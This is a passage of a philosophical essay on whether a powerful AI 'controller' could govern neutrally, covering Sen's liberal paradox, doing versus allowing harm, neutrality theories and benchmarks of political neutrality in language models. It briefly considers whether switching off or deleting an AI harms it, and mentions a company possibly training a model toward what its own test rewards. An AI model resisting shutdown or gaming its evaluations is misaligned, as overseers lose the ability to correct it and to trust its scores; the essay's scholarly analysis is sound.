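Consent makes some apparent harms permissible, but people disagree about which ones. Mill thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom. On this view, the right to one's freedom is *inalienable*, which the legal scholar Randy Barnett defines as meaning that the holder's consent is not enough to extinguish the right or transfer it to somebody else. Block, who quotes this definition in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, thinks that people can sell themselves, while Kinsella thinks they can't, although both are libertarians who want to base law on property and consent.

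A controller could not stay out of a dispute over whether a person can sell himself into slavery. Suppose a man does so and tries to leave a year later. He is stealing from the buyer by running away if the contract is valid, and the buyer is kidnapping him by locking the door if it isn't. Whichever of them the controller stopped, it would be preventing harm by its own standards.

### Corwin's simulated minds

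A controller that only prevents harm must still decide whom to protect. Justin Corwin's plan is to simulate minds, hurt them and delete them. He would run them on his own matter, and no existing person would notice. The controller could treat this as his private business if the simulated minds don't count, but it would have to stop a mass killing if they do.

Yudkowsky answered by asking whether Corwin would like to discover that he was a model in someone's imagination and had no rights as a citizen. That is a strong argument for protecting minds much like ours, but it helps less with simpler ones. Corwin could make his minds a little less capable each time he asked, and the Sysop would eventually have to say yes, but Yudkowsky did not say how capable a mind had to be to count as a citizen.

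Children clearly count, but they can't yet give valid consent, and Mill excluded them from his principle for that reason. A controller that follows Mill would let a Jehovah's Witness die if she refused a blood transfusion because her religion forbids it. But if her four-year-old son needs a transfusion and she refuses it, she is deciding for another person, and courts in Britain and the United States usually order the transfusion. Most people would want the controller to do the same, but it would then have to judge what is good for the boy, and his mother believes the transfusion will do him lasting spiritual harm.

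Animals raise the problem on a larger scale. If fish count as much as people, the villagers' nets do far more harm than the farmer's dam. If no animal counts, anyone may torture a dog on their own land. Nozick considered the middle position that animals, but not people, may be sacrificed for the greater benefit of others. He doubted that this was a complete account of how even animals may be treated. Many countries compromise by banning cruelty to animals but allowing people to kill them for food, which both vegetarians and farmers can criticise.

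AI systems could also become candidates for protection. Many philosophers think this depends on *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue for a different test, taken from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. Rawls counted someone as a full member of society if they had the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could have both capacities without feeling anything. They don't believe current systems have them, and they expect an AI would acquire them only if people deliberately designed it to.

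The two tests can lead to different rulings on Corwin's experiment. A controller that protected only sentient beings might let him delete a mind that felt nothing but had long-term plans and a sense of fairness. One that protected only persons in Rawls's sense might let him hurt a mind that felt pain but lasted only a few minutes, because Rawls had in mind capacities that people exercise over a whole life. The controller could protect both kinds of mind, but it would then have to block many more of the programs that people might run on their own computers.

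Even after deciding that an AI was a person, the controller would need to know what harms it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses to the possibility of artificial persons:

- add sentience to Rawls's test
- abandon the test
- give artificial persons the same rights as humans
- accept them as persons but rethink what people and AIs owe each other.

They tentatively favour rethinking, because artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time and what they need to go on existing. Switching a program off for a year might not harm it if it resumed exactly where it stopped, but locking up a human for a year plainly does harm. It is less clear whether deleting one of two identical copies kills anyone.

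### Sen's liberal paradox

Even if the controller had settled all of this and given everyone a private sphere in which to do as they liked, that liberty could conflict with the *weak Pareto principle*, Arrow's seemingly safe condition that an option everyone prefers to another must rank above it. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that the conflict can arise with even a very small amount of personal liberty.

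Sen's examples of liberty were modest. Society should let you sleep on your belly even if most people are nosy enough to want you on your back. His formal condition asks only that at least two people each have one pair of options between which their own preference is decisive. He then imagined a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. There are three options:

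- *a*: Prude reads the book
- *b*: Lewd reads the book
- *c*: nobody reads it.

Prude would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's shock, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
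| Prude | *c* | *a* | *b* |
| Lewd | *a* | *b* | *c* |

The paradox follows in three steps:

1. Options *a* and *c* differ only in whether Prude reads the book, so the choice between them is his. He prefers *c*, so *c* ranks above *a*.
2. Options *b* and *c* differ only in whether Lewd reads it, so that choice is Lewd's. He prefers *b*, so *b* ranks above *c*.
3. Both of them prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* ranks above *b*.

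Therefore *a* ranks above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. Whichever option the controller picks, another ranks higher. If it picks *a*, Prude has to read a book he doesn't want to read. If it picks *c*, Lewd can't read a book he wants to read. If it picks *b*, both would have preferred *a*.

The result doesn't depend on the two private choices having an option in common. Suppose one person decides between *w* and *x*, another decides between *y* and *z*, and their preferences are as follows:

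- First person: *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*
- Second person: *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*

The first person's liberty requires ranking *w* above *x*, and the second's requires ranking *y* above *z*. Both prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, so the ranking is again circular. Sen's theorem is also harder to escape than Arrow's in one respect, because it doesn't assume that the collective order of two options is independent of what people think of a third.

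Changing the definition of freedom may not help either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as the absence of domination, when stated in Sen's terms, leads to a version of the same paradox.

### Replies to the paradox

Nozick replied that rights limit the outcomes society can choose from, rather than ranking them. If Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it, those decisions produce *b*, and society has nothing left to rank. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, agrees that the theorem rests on a misleading idea of liberty and lists several other critics who think so.

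An example by the philosopher Allan Gibbard supports them. Two neighbours each choose whether to paint their own house white or pink. One wants the houses to match, and the other wants them to differ. If liberty means that each must get the outcome they prefer whenever two outcomes differ only in the colour of their own house, then no pair of colours meets this requirement. When the houses match, the second neighbour is entitled to a change, and when they differ, the first one is. This conflict arises even without the weak Pareto principle. But nobody's freedom is in danger, because each neighbour still chooses the colour of their own house, although one of them is disappointed with the result.

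Nozick's reply suits a controller that only prevents harm, since such a controller never promised to give people the outcome they all like best. Prude and Lewd would still both have preferred *a* to what they get. The reply also assumes that the controller has decided who owns the book, because Lewd has no right to read Prude's copy.

Gibbard's own solution, published in 1974, lets people waive their rights. If Prude insists on *c* over *a*, Lewd will use his right to get *b* instead of *c*, and Prude likes *b* even less than *a*. Gibbard therefore treats Prude's right as waived, and the result is *a*. This is sensible advice for Prude, but it would be more troubling for a controller to treat the right as waived without asking him, because he may think it wrong to read the book whatever Lewd does.

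The two could make a contract instead. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), they agree that only Prude will read the book, because each cares so strongly about what the other reads. If both sign freely, it is hard to see how either has lost any liberty. But Prude would still rather not read the book, so once Lewd has promised not to read it, Prude has a reason to turn the pages without taking anything in. Sen thought that enforcing such a contract would itself threaten liberty. A controller could enforce it perfectly, but only by monitoring Prude's mind.

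Another approach is to ignore preferences about other people's lives, which Ronald Dworkin called *external preferences*. He argued that counting these preferences makes people's chances depend on how much others respect or like them. Counting only what each reader wants for himself gives *b*, because Lewd wants to read and Prude doesn't. H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out some of a person's preferences could equally be described as counting that person for less than others.

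A rule of ignoring external preferences would also be hard to apply to the river. The villagers want the farmer not to pollute water they hold sacred. The controller could classify this as a nosy preference about how the farmer uses his land, like Prude's wish to keep Lewd from reading, or it could decide that the villagers have an interest of their own in worshipping at a clean river. Its choice would determine whether the pollution counted as harmless or as a serious harm.

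### Standing by

A controller that stopped only the harm people do to each other would prevent murders but not famines. Its defenders might say that it is less responsible for harm it allows than for harm it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the main arguments. James Rachels compared two men who want their young cousins dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns what could justify an act. Two unjustified acts may be equally bad, even if it takes a much stronger reason to justify killing someone than to justify not saving them.

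Quinn based this on people's authority over their own bodies. If others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Fiona Woollard extended the argument to belongings. For something to be really yours, others must not damage it, and you must not be required to use it constantly for their benefit. So you need both protection against harm and some freedom to let harm happen.

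The first half of this argument applies fully to a controller, since people need protection from it at least as much as from each other. The second half protects the helper, but a controller that could warn a village about a flood with no body, savings or free time at stake would have little excuse for saying nothing. Perhaps a controller that was itself a person could claim some freedom from other people's demands, but giving one warning would hardly infringe that freedom.

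Help that uses somebody else's property is different. If the controller fed hungry villagers with the farmer's grain, the farmer could object. That objection could justify some restraint, but it would depend on the grain belonging to the farmer, which it does only under the controller's own rules.

It would also be hard to distinguish the harms a controller caused from those it merely allowed. On one test, an agent merely allows a harm if it would have happened in the agent's absence. Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death when a colleague would otherwise have done exactly the same. The officer plainly kills the prisoner, but the test implies that he merely allowed the death. The test is even less useful for the Sysop, which would run beneath all matter and so would itself move a knife if it carried out a request to do so.

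A controller could also do harm by taking away people's defences. On Woollard's account, the absence of a barrier that belonged to the victim can be part of what harms them. If the controller promised to manage the river, removed the villagers' flood wall on that basis, and then let the river rise, it could not claim merely to have stood by. The same applies if it disarms everyone and then ignores an attack.

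A rule against doing harm also doesn't settle what the controller should do when it can redirect a danger, such as by diverting a flood from five houses to one. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the trolley problem, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Many philosophers think this is permissible, though Thomson later decided that it wasn't. Frances Kamm points out that if there were five people on each track, the bystander would have to leave the trolley alone. This suggests that doing harm still differs from allowing it. If saving enough lives can outweigh that difference, the controller would have to decide how many are enough.

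### An order without a ruler

Some critics of the single controller would rather rely on voluntary dealings among many people and AIs. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue that even a successful attempt to build one ruling AI would produce a benevolent dictator. They describe civilisation as an existing superintelligence. It has no single goal, but people usually make voluntary deals only if they expect to benefit, so such deals tend to leave some people better off and nobody worse off. They would therefore give many AIs to different owners with different aims and have these AIs check one another. Nobody would first have to solve the philosophical problem of what humanity wants.

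Their proposal still relies on enforcement. To defend against weapons built by advanced nanotechnology, they suggest a network of automated watchers that also watch each other. It would hold an "effective monopoly of force, enforcing rules of voluntarism", and would act at once against any watcher that malfunctioned. Everyone would live under one set of rules, though not under a single ruler. The watchers would still need rules on whether Corwin's minds count and whether a man who has sold himself may leave.

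Somebody would also have to decide what people owned before they began to trade. Peterson and colleagues think AI may leave human skills with little or no economic value, and they suggest a one-time distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. This proposal is similar to Yudkowsky's division of the Solar System and raises the same questions about latecomers.

Spreading power out has advantages. An attacker who corrupted one watcher would still face the others, and people with opposing interests could inspect an open design before anyone deployed it. But Peterson and colleagues admit that the side that finished first might strike before the others were ready, and see no simple answer to this. They also take comfort in civilisation having survived powerful corporations and states. That is weaker evidence than they suggest, because those institutions are made up of people,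 who can resign, leak documents or refuse orders.

### How minimal a minimal morality is

Defenders of a harm-only controller could accept nearly all of this and rightly reply that a minimal morality still imposes far less than a full one. A controller that bans murder, theft and fraud has to rank people's claims, as does one that assigns everybody a religion and a career, but the first is less intrusive because it leaves people free to be monks or gamblers. People who disagree about nearly everything else can also accept a ban on murder, each for their own reasons.

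A few rules can still place a heavy burden on people. A rule that only protects existing property is short, but it may require a starving man to stay out of a full granary even if he will die without the food. A single clause about which simulated minds count could decide the fate of more beings than have ever lived on Earth.

The weak claim therefore still applies to a controller that only prevents harm, because it has to rank the interests of confectioners and doctors, or of drivers and bystanders, before it can tell which of them is doing harm. The middle claim doesn't apply if the controller only blocks acts, as with the sluices on the river. The strong claim is harder to judge, because a ban on murder needs no disputed view of the good life, but a decision about a child's transfusion or a sacred river may be difficult to make without one.

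## Whether the controller can be neutral between ways of life

A controller ruling on a child's transfusion or a sacred river could try not to favour anyone's conception of the good. If it succeeded, the strong claim would be false. Political philosophers call this ideal *neutrality*, and Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* starts from its most familiar case, that a state should treat Christians and Jews alike. Richard Arneson explains in *Liberal neutrality on the good* that supporters see neutrality as extending religious tolerance to every dispute about what makes a life worthwhile. A neutral state would not favour scholars over athletes, just as it would not favour Protestants over Catholics.

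### Effect, aim and justification

Gerald Gaus complains in *Liberal Neutrality* that philosophers know whether they are for or against neutrality but are confused about what it is. Three meanings matter most here:

- *Neutrality of effect*: the rules make no way of life fare better than another.
- *Neutrality of aim*: whoever makes the rules is not trying to make one way of life fare better.
- *Neutrality of justification*: the reasons for the rules do not rely on one way of life being superior to another.

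Neutrality of effect fails even in a simple case. Suppose a controller divides 100 units of energy equally between two communities. One lives simply and needs 20 units. The other is devoted to running an enormous simulated cathedral, which takes 80. With 50 units each, the first community has 30 to spare, while the second is 30 short and may have to give up its way of life.

The controller could give them 20 and 80 instead, but then each community's share depends on how much the other wants. If the second community enlarges its cathedral until it needs 180 units, the two need 200 in total, and the controller can meet only half of each community's needs, by giving them 10 and 90. The first community loses half its energy, although it asked for nothing new. Rawls thought that people can reasonably adjust their aims to the resources they can fairly expect, which is a good reason not to reduce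 the first community's share.

Rules about personal freedom have unequal effects too. If the controller lets everyone leave their community, communities that depend on keeping their young people will shrink. If it lets communities stop their members from leaving, it helps those communities and disadvantages others that the members might have joined. Rawls thought it futile to try to offset such effects, and De Vries (2020) also argues that states cannot avoid giving some conceptions of the good an advantage.

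A controller can be neutral in its aims more easily than in its effects. In 1961, the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that closed shops on Sundays. Abraham Braunfeld, an Orthodox Jewish shopkeeper in Philadelphia, already closed on Saturdays for religious reasons, so the law left him with one fewer trading day than his Christian competitors. The Court accepted that the state wanted to give people a common day of rest. If so, the law was neutral in aim but not in effect.

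A policy can also have a neutral justification without a neutral aim. A ruler might promote the majority's religion only because shared worship keeps the peace. His aim isn't neutral, since he is trying to help one religion, but his justification may be, since it doesn't assume that the religion is true or its way of life better.

An AI's real aims might be hard to discover. If neutrality of justification requires only that a good neutral reason for a rule exists, people can check the rule without knowing those aims. Most philosophers who defend neutrality today mean something like this.

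### What makes a reason acceptable

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls began from the fact that reasonable people disagree about religion and morality even when they think carefully. They disagree because the questions are hard and people bring different experiences to them. Rawls called these sources of disagreement the *burdens of judgment*. Someone who accepts them can still be sure of their own religion, but has to admit that others can reasonably reject it. Forcing those people to live by it would then fail to respect them as equals.

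Philosophers who share this general approach set different conditions:

- *Rawls*: political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse.
- *Charles Larmore*, in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999): the basic principles that a state enforces must be ones that the people they bind could rationally accept.
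- *Ronald Dworkin*, in *Liberalism* (1978): political decisions must be independent, as far as possible, of any particular conception of the good life.
- *Jonathan Quong*, in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011): laws must be justifiable to an idealised group of citizens who already agree that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people.
- *Gaus*, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011): a moral demand has authority only if every normal moral agent has sufficient reason to adopt the rule behind it and to agree that the rule requires the act, and if people generally follow the rule.

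A controller that gave the village all the water because worship is nobler than farming would clearly fail Dworkin's test. One that divided the water equally because both sides could plan around equal shares would probably pass. It would also pass Quong's test if equal shares were a plausible reading of fairness.

Gaus's test differs in that people do not need to share the same reasons. *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012) explains that this approach rests on the idea that people have different reasons for acting, and that coercing them treats them as free and equal only if they have sufficient reason *of their own* to comply. A Catholic might accept a ban on murder because he believes life is sacred, and an atheist because she wants to be safe.

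Under Gaus's test, each person compares a proposed rule with having no rule on the matter. Suppose that without a rule, the farmer and the villagers would feud over the dam, and each side would get 45% of the water while the rest went to waste. If both sides care only about water, each will reject any rule that gives it less than 45%. An equal split therefore passes, but a 60:40 split fails because the side getting 40% would reject it.

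Suppose that one villager thinks any official division of the river is sacrilege and would rather have the feud. No division passes, so the feud continues. As with Nash's bargaining rule, the outcome depends heavily on what happens if people don't agree. Gaus could treat the absence of a rule as a state of liberty in which nobody is coercing anyone. A controller with power over the river has no such starting point, because letting the feud continue would also be its decision.

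### Values that neutrality takes for granted

Critics object that neutrality rests on values of its own, most clearly equality. A community that believes unbelievers should have fewer rights rejects the equal respect on which Larmore and Dworkin rely. Larmore accepts this, and argues that equal respect is the moral basis of political liberalism and binds people whether or not they agree with it. On his view, the state should be neutral between reasonable views of the good life but can't be neutral about everything.

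It is harder to be neutral about autonomy, because many people value it as part of a good life and others don't. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), fundamentalist Christian parents in Tennessee objected to the reading books at their children's school. They believed it was against their religion to expose children to other outlooks without teaching them that those outlooks were wrong. A federal appeals court ruled for the school.

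Rawls tried to avoid taking sides in such cases by asking less of schools. They should teach children their rights as citizens, including that leaving a religion is not a crime, without teaching that it's better to choose your own way of life. But he admitted that this might have much the same effect as teaching children to value autonomy, and that people might have to accept that effect with regret. His reason for the requirement is neutral between the two outlooks, but the parents could fairly reply that they were worried about its effect.

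A second objection is that people disagree about justice as deeply as they do about the good life. If reasonable disagreement prevents a controller from acting on a view of the good life, it should also prevent the controller from acting on a view about fair shares, and then the controller could not divide the river.

Quong replies that reasonable citizens who argue about justice share some basic premises, such as that everyone is free and equal, and disagree about what follows, whereas citizens who argue about the good may share no premises. A farmer who wants equal shares of the river's water and a villager who wants shares based on need can both appeal to fairness. If another villager says that the river is a god and nobody may divide it, the farmer has no reason to accept her premise.

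This reply gives a principled reason for treating justice differently, but it relies partly on excluding some people. Quong's idealised citizens already accept freedom, equality and fairness, so people who reject those ideas have no say in whether a law is justified. Gaus avoids treating justice differently by applying his test to rules of justice as well. He also calls neutrality a radical principle, and many ordinary laws would struggle to pass his test.

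Neutral reasons may also leave too many questions open. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) points out that Rawls expected shared reasons to settle constitutional essentials, such as basic rights, but not most detailed political questions. The paper applies this to software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If its designers make it more cautious, courts will detain more people who would have done no harm, but release fewer who would go on to commit crimes. Reasonable people can disagree about the right balance because they weigh the effects of prison and crime differently.

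A controller would face this choice every time it decided how readily to block an act that looked dangerous. Stone and Mittelstadt allow an exception for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, where shared reasons may settle more questions. A controller would be such a system. But most of its work would still be detailed decisions, each with several answers that might pass a test of neutrality. For example, Harsanyi's rule and Rawls's give different weight to the worst-off person, though neither relies on a view of the good life.

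### Goods that need public support

*Perfectionists* think governments may promote good ways of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, they all hold that some activities, relationships and states of affairs are good in themselves, not because people want or enjoy them. A perfectionist might say that understanding physics is worthwhile even for someone who would rather count blades of grass.

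Joseph Raz, a liberal and a perfectionist, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* that autonomy is valuable only if people use it to pursue worthwhile things, and that they need a good range of worthwhile options. These options often depend on other people. Nobody can become an orchestral violinist alone, and a language dies if children stop learning it. Raz therefore thought governments should support valuable options, mostly through means such as subsidies rather than force. In *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Steven Wall also argues that a liberal state should promote the good.

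This fits many people's views about particular policies. In *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, Mang asks whether a state should support art because art contributes to a good life, and whether it should discourage addiction to hard drugs because addiction can seriously harm people. Most neutralists have to say no to both, but many ordinary people would say yes. Neutralists can often support the same policies for different reasons. For example, they might discourage hard drugs because addiction leads to theft or leaves children without care.

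Art is harder to defend this way. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggested that people who want such goods could pay for them together if nearly everyone agreed on how to share the costs. Dworkin argued in *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* (1985) that a state may protect a rich cultural structure to give later generations more options, without judging which of those options are best. But a thousand new slot-machine games would also add options, and few supporters of public funding would want to pay for them, so somebody still has to decide what makes a culture rich.

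Quong also objects that a state which subsidises opera to make people's lives go better is being disrespectful, because it must think they would spend the money less well themselves. Perfectionists can reply that the state need not think anyone foolish. Even if every opera lover chooses sensibly, the opera house may close, because no one person can keep it open.

In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher, another perfectionist, considered a more practical argument for neutrality. Governments have great wealth and a near-monopoly on force, so it may be safer to forbid them to promote any ideal than to trust them to choose a good one. Sher didn't think this was enough to justify neutrality. The argument is stronger against a controller, because voters may remove a government that promotes a mistaken ideal, while a controller with direct control over resources could keep promoting one indefinitely.

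### Equal help

The ruler who promotes the majority's religion to keep the peace may satisfy neutrality of justification, but members of other religions still seem to have a complaint. Alan Patten's *Equal Recognition* (2014) tries to explain this complaint through *neutrality of treatment*, which requires the state to be equally accommodating towards different conceptions of the good, in the help it gives them and the obstacles it puts in their way. It doesn't require them to be equally successful. The ruler fails this test, whatever his reasons. The controller that gave each community 50 units of energy could pass it, even though one community did badly.

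The difficulty is deciding what counts as equal help. Suppose a controller has 100 units to divide between two religions, one with 90 members and the other with 10. If it gives each religion 50, each member of the smaller one gets 5 units and each member of the larger one gets about 0.56. If it gives one unit per person, the smaller religion gets 10 units in total and can't build a temple that takes 30, while the larger one can build three.

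De Vries argues that every version of this approach, whether the state tries to equalise resources or welfare, fails to respect citizens as moral equals. He allows lotteries a role only under limited conditions. Patten's test still identifies a real wrong in the ruler's case, but it is less useful for the temples, where the controller must first decide whether it owes equal treatment to religions or to people.

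### Governing from outside and from within

The philosophers discussed so far mostly had law in mind. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that neutrality of justification is feasible for law but much harder for the software through which people now communicate and trade. He distinguishes *extrinsic* from *intermediary* power. Extrinsic power sets limits from outside, as a river's banks direct the water, and leaves people to deal with each other directly within those limits. Intermediary power shapes how people deal with each other, and Lazar compares it to the bonds that hold water molecules together.

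One reason for the difference is the number of decisions. A law on speech can ban threats and leave everything else unregulated. A social media platform has to put posts in some order, so it has to decide which permitted posts people will see. Showing the newest first is still a choice, because it favours whoever posts most often. A service can encrypt private messages so that its owners can't read them, but Lazar points out that encryption is also a design choice.

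States and platforms also have different defaults. In ordinary life, people can do most things unless a law forbids it, so a state can permit something without endorsing it. On a platform, people can do only what the software enables. Designers may enable something by accident, but if they find out and could stop it, leaving it in place becomes a choice. Lazar thinks this implicates them in what users do far more than a state is implicated by not forbidding something. Designers also can't use a standard defence of neutral law, that unequal outcomes result from people's free choices, because they selected the options.

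Lazar's remaining reason is that platforms that leave people alone tend to become toxic, because users are often anonymous, meet only briefly and get attention for picking fights. Rawls had hoped that leaving people free to disagree would produce a stable society. Lazar concludes that designers should still aim for a society with many ways of life, even if they can't justify every decision neutrally.

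This argument may go too far where a system treats everything alike. A postal service carries sermons and atheist pamphlets for the same price, and nobody thinks it endorses both. It could open the letters and refuse some, but it has a neutral reason not to. Lazar accepts that some software works like a pipe that ignores what passes through it, and describes the contrast with ordinary life as a matter of degree.

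The kind of power a controller had would depend on its design. One that only opened and closed sluices would govern from outside, and the farmer and the villagers could go on bargaining, marrying or quarrelling without it. The Sysop would have something much closer to intermediary power, because every act would be a request that it carried out. Lazar imagines a similar case, a virtual society called Pre-Emptopolis whose software makes it impossible to break the designers' rules. The designers would have made possible everything people did there.

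Yudkowsky's transparent interface could make the Sysop more like the postal service. If it carried out every request that affected only the requester's own matter, it could justify doing so without judging what people made with it. But people also share news, look for partners and argue in public, and if the Sysop arranged those meetings, it would have to decide who came first. To stay neutral, a controller would therefore do better to enforce boundaries and let people handle as much as possible between themselves. That would not settle the dispute over the river, which is about where the boundary should be.

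### Measuring neutrality in language models

Researchers have tried to measure neutrality in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no model can fully achieve it, for several reasons:

- There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too.
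- Taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger.
- Neutrality itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility.
- Nobody can fully predict an action's consequences or be sure of the intention behind it, so nobody can confirm that it was neutral.
- Models learn from biased text and from people with biases, and their answers vary at random, so even a model that was neutral on average could give a biased answer.

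Most of these points count more against neutrality of effect or aim than against neutrality of justification. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality of justification may be possible if people accept that it depends on values such as tolerance, so their title overstates what they argue. They follow Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and suggest eight ways to approximate it. Four concern single answers, three concern a system's behaviour as a whole, and one concerns all the systems people can choose from.

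| Level | Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds useful information |
| Answer | Avoidance | Saying something related without answering | Can confuse people or hint at a view |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Giving all the reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer may still persuade |
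| System | Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whoever asks | Ignores people's circumstances |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own leanings | May reinforce their biases |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's known biases | Leaves the biases in place |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering many systems with different biases | Some may be unsafe or spread falsehoods |

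Fisher and colleagues then tested which of the four answer-level techniques models already used. They wrote or collected questions about voting, human rights, harmful requests, political opinions and conspiracy theories, and decided which response would be best for each kind. For example, they wanted direct answers to questions about how to vote and a range of views in response to political opinion questions. The 150 opinion questions, each worded 20 ways, made up 3,000 prompts by themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the responses by technique, and two people checked a sample of 15 from each set, with 75% agreement.

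GPT-4o gave several views on 99.3% of the opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21% of them and Meta's Llama 3.3 on about 8%. GPT-4o refused every harmful request, but R1 failed to refuse 83% of them and Llama 30%. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), Stanford HAI's summary of the work, reports that the open-source models among the ten tested were generally more biased and more willing to engage with harmful content.

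These results are only a rough guide, because GPT-4o did best in a test that it also graded, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. A deeper problem is that the researchers had to decide which questions were settled before they could measure neutrality. They based the human rights questions on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted direct answers, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of their standard when it gave several views on 69% of them. That standard is defensible, but it means the test treats human rights as settled and most other political questions as open.

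In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a test of its own. It was under pressure from the Trump administration, which had barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that put "ideological agendas" ahead of accuracy. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reported these scores:

| Model | Even-handedness |
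|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic wants Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic's test of this didn't rank its own model first, which makes the results somewhat more credible, but a company that designs both a model and its test may train the model towards what the test rewards. The scores also describe 2025 models, not their successors.

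*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes letting the people who disagree judge whether an AI's answer is neutral. Researchers would ask each side whether an answer fairly included its view, among others, and choose the answer with the highest equal approval from both sides. If 70% of one side and 20% of the other approved of one answer, 45% of each side approved of a second, and 15% of each approved of a third, the researchers would choose the second.

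Stray prefers this to training a model to have no influence on anyone's opinions. Such a model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. But his measure needs someone to decide which groups count as sides. If an AI had to satisfy people who believe the Earth is flat, it would have to hedge about a well-established fact.

### Why balanced answers are not enough

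A controller could do very well on all of these tests and still govern unfairly. An answer can include several views, and the user can ignore it, but a controller has to choose when it makes a ruling. It could explain the farmer's case and the villagers' case so well that 90% of each side approved of the explanation, and then send all the water to the farm.

Few of the eight techniques help with this. If the controller refuses to decide who gets the river's water, the farmer upstream keeps it. The controller can describe every reasonable division of the water but carry out only one. It could match each person's own values in private matters, such as how they furnish their home, but not when the farmer's values require a dam that the villagers' values forbid. Uniform neutrality carries over best, since the controller can apply the same rule whoever asks. But the same rule can burden some people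 more than others, as Pennsylvania's Sunday law burdened Braunfeld more than his competitors.

The tests can also miss disputes that matter to the governed. Measures of bias between the American left and right reveal little about how a system would treat a village that worships its river. Researchers would need to study the system's rulings as well as its answers to questions. They could give it many disputes over land, water or noise, change only the religion or way of life on each side, and see which side it ruled against. They would also need to examine its general rules, because a rule that gave no weight to sacredness could pass this test even if the villagers lost every time.

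### A fixed floor with differences above it

Some researchers think AI should not aim to be neutral between people's values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that an AI should have a fixed floor of values and adapt to different cultures only above it. The floor consists of competence at solving the user's problem, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and the last three limit how the AI may pursue the first. A medical assistant, for example, could not exaggerate a treatment's benefits to get a patient to take it.

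Above the floor, the AI can follow local conventions, such as language, date formats and religious holidays. It can also vary its substantive advice where reasonable people make different trade-offs, such as between economic growth and conservation, or between personal independence and duties to family. It can't adopt a local value that falls below the floor, for example by helping someone pay a bribe because everybody there does it.

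Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that many widespread values are harmful. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and a report that 67 countries criminalise same-sex relations. An AI that reflected local majorities would have to go along with such practices in many places. If its designers override the majority, they have given up neutrality, so they should say openly which values they are protecting.

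Critics could call the floor a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but argue that each part is judged by something other than popular opinion. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on the outcomes of the advice, honesty on whether the AI's statements match what it represents as true, and lawfulness on whether people apply rules predictably and without favouritism.

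This is a good answer for accuracy, but it makes the floor too low to do what Kazeev and Phan want. A caste law can be predictable, and an AI can describe it accurately, enforce it competently and be honest about doing so. They say that the rule of law doesn't require obedience to every unjust statute, but none of their four standards explains what makes a statute unjust. Adding equal rights to the floor would rule out the caste law, but equal rights are a moral standard that many people reject, and no measurement could show that those people are wrong.

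Their floor would guide a controller even less than a chatbot, because a controller makes the laws it is supposed to respect. Competence doesn't help with conflicts either, because Kazeev and Phan measure competence against the user's goal, and the farmer and the villagers have different goals. Where a goal is in dispute, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off and say an AI should present the range of reasonable views. A chatbot can stop after presenting those views, but a controller would still have to decide how to set the sluices.

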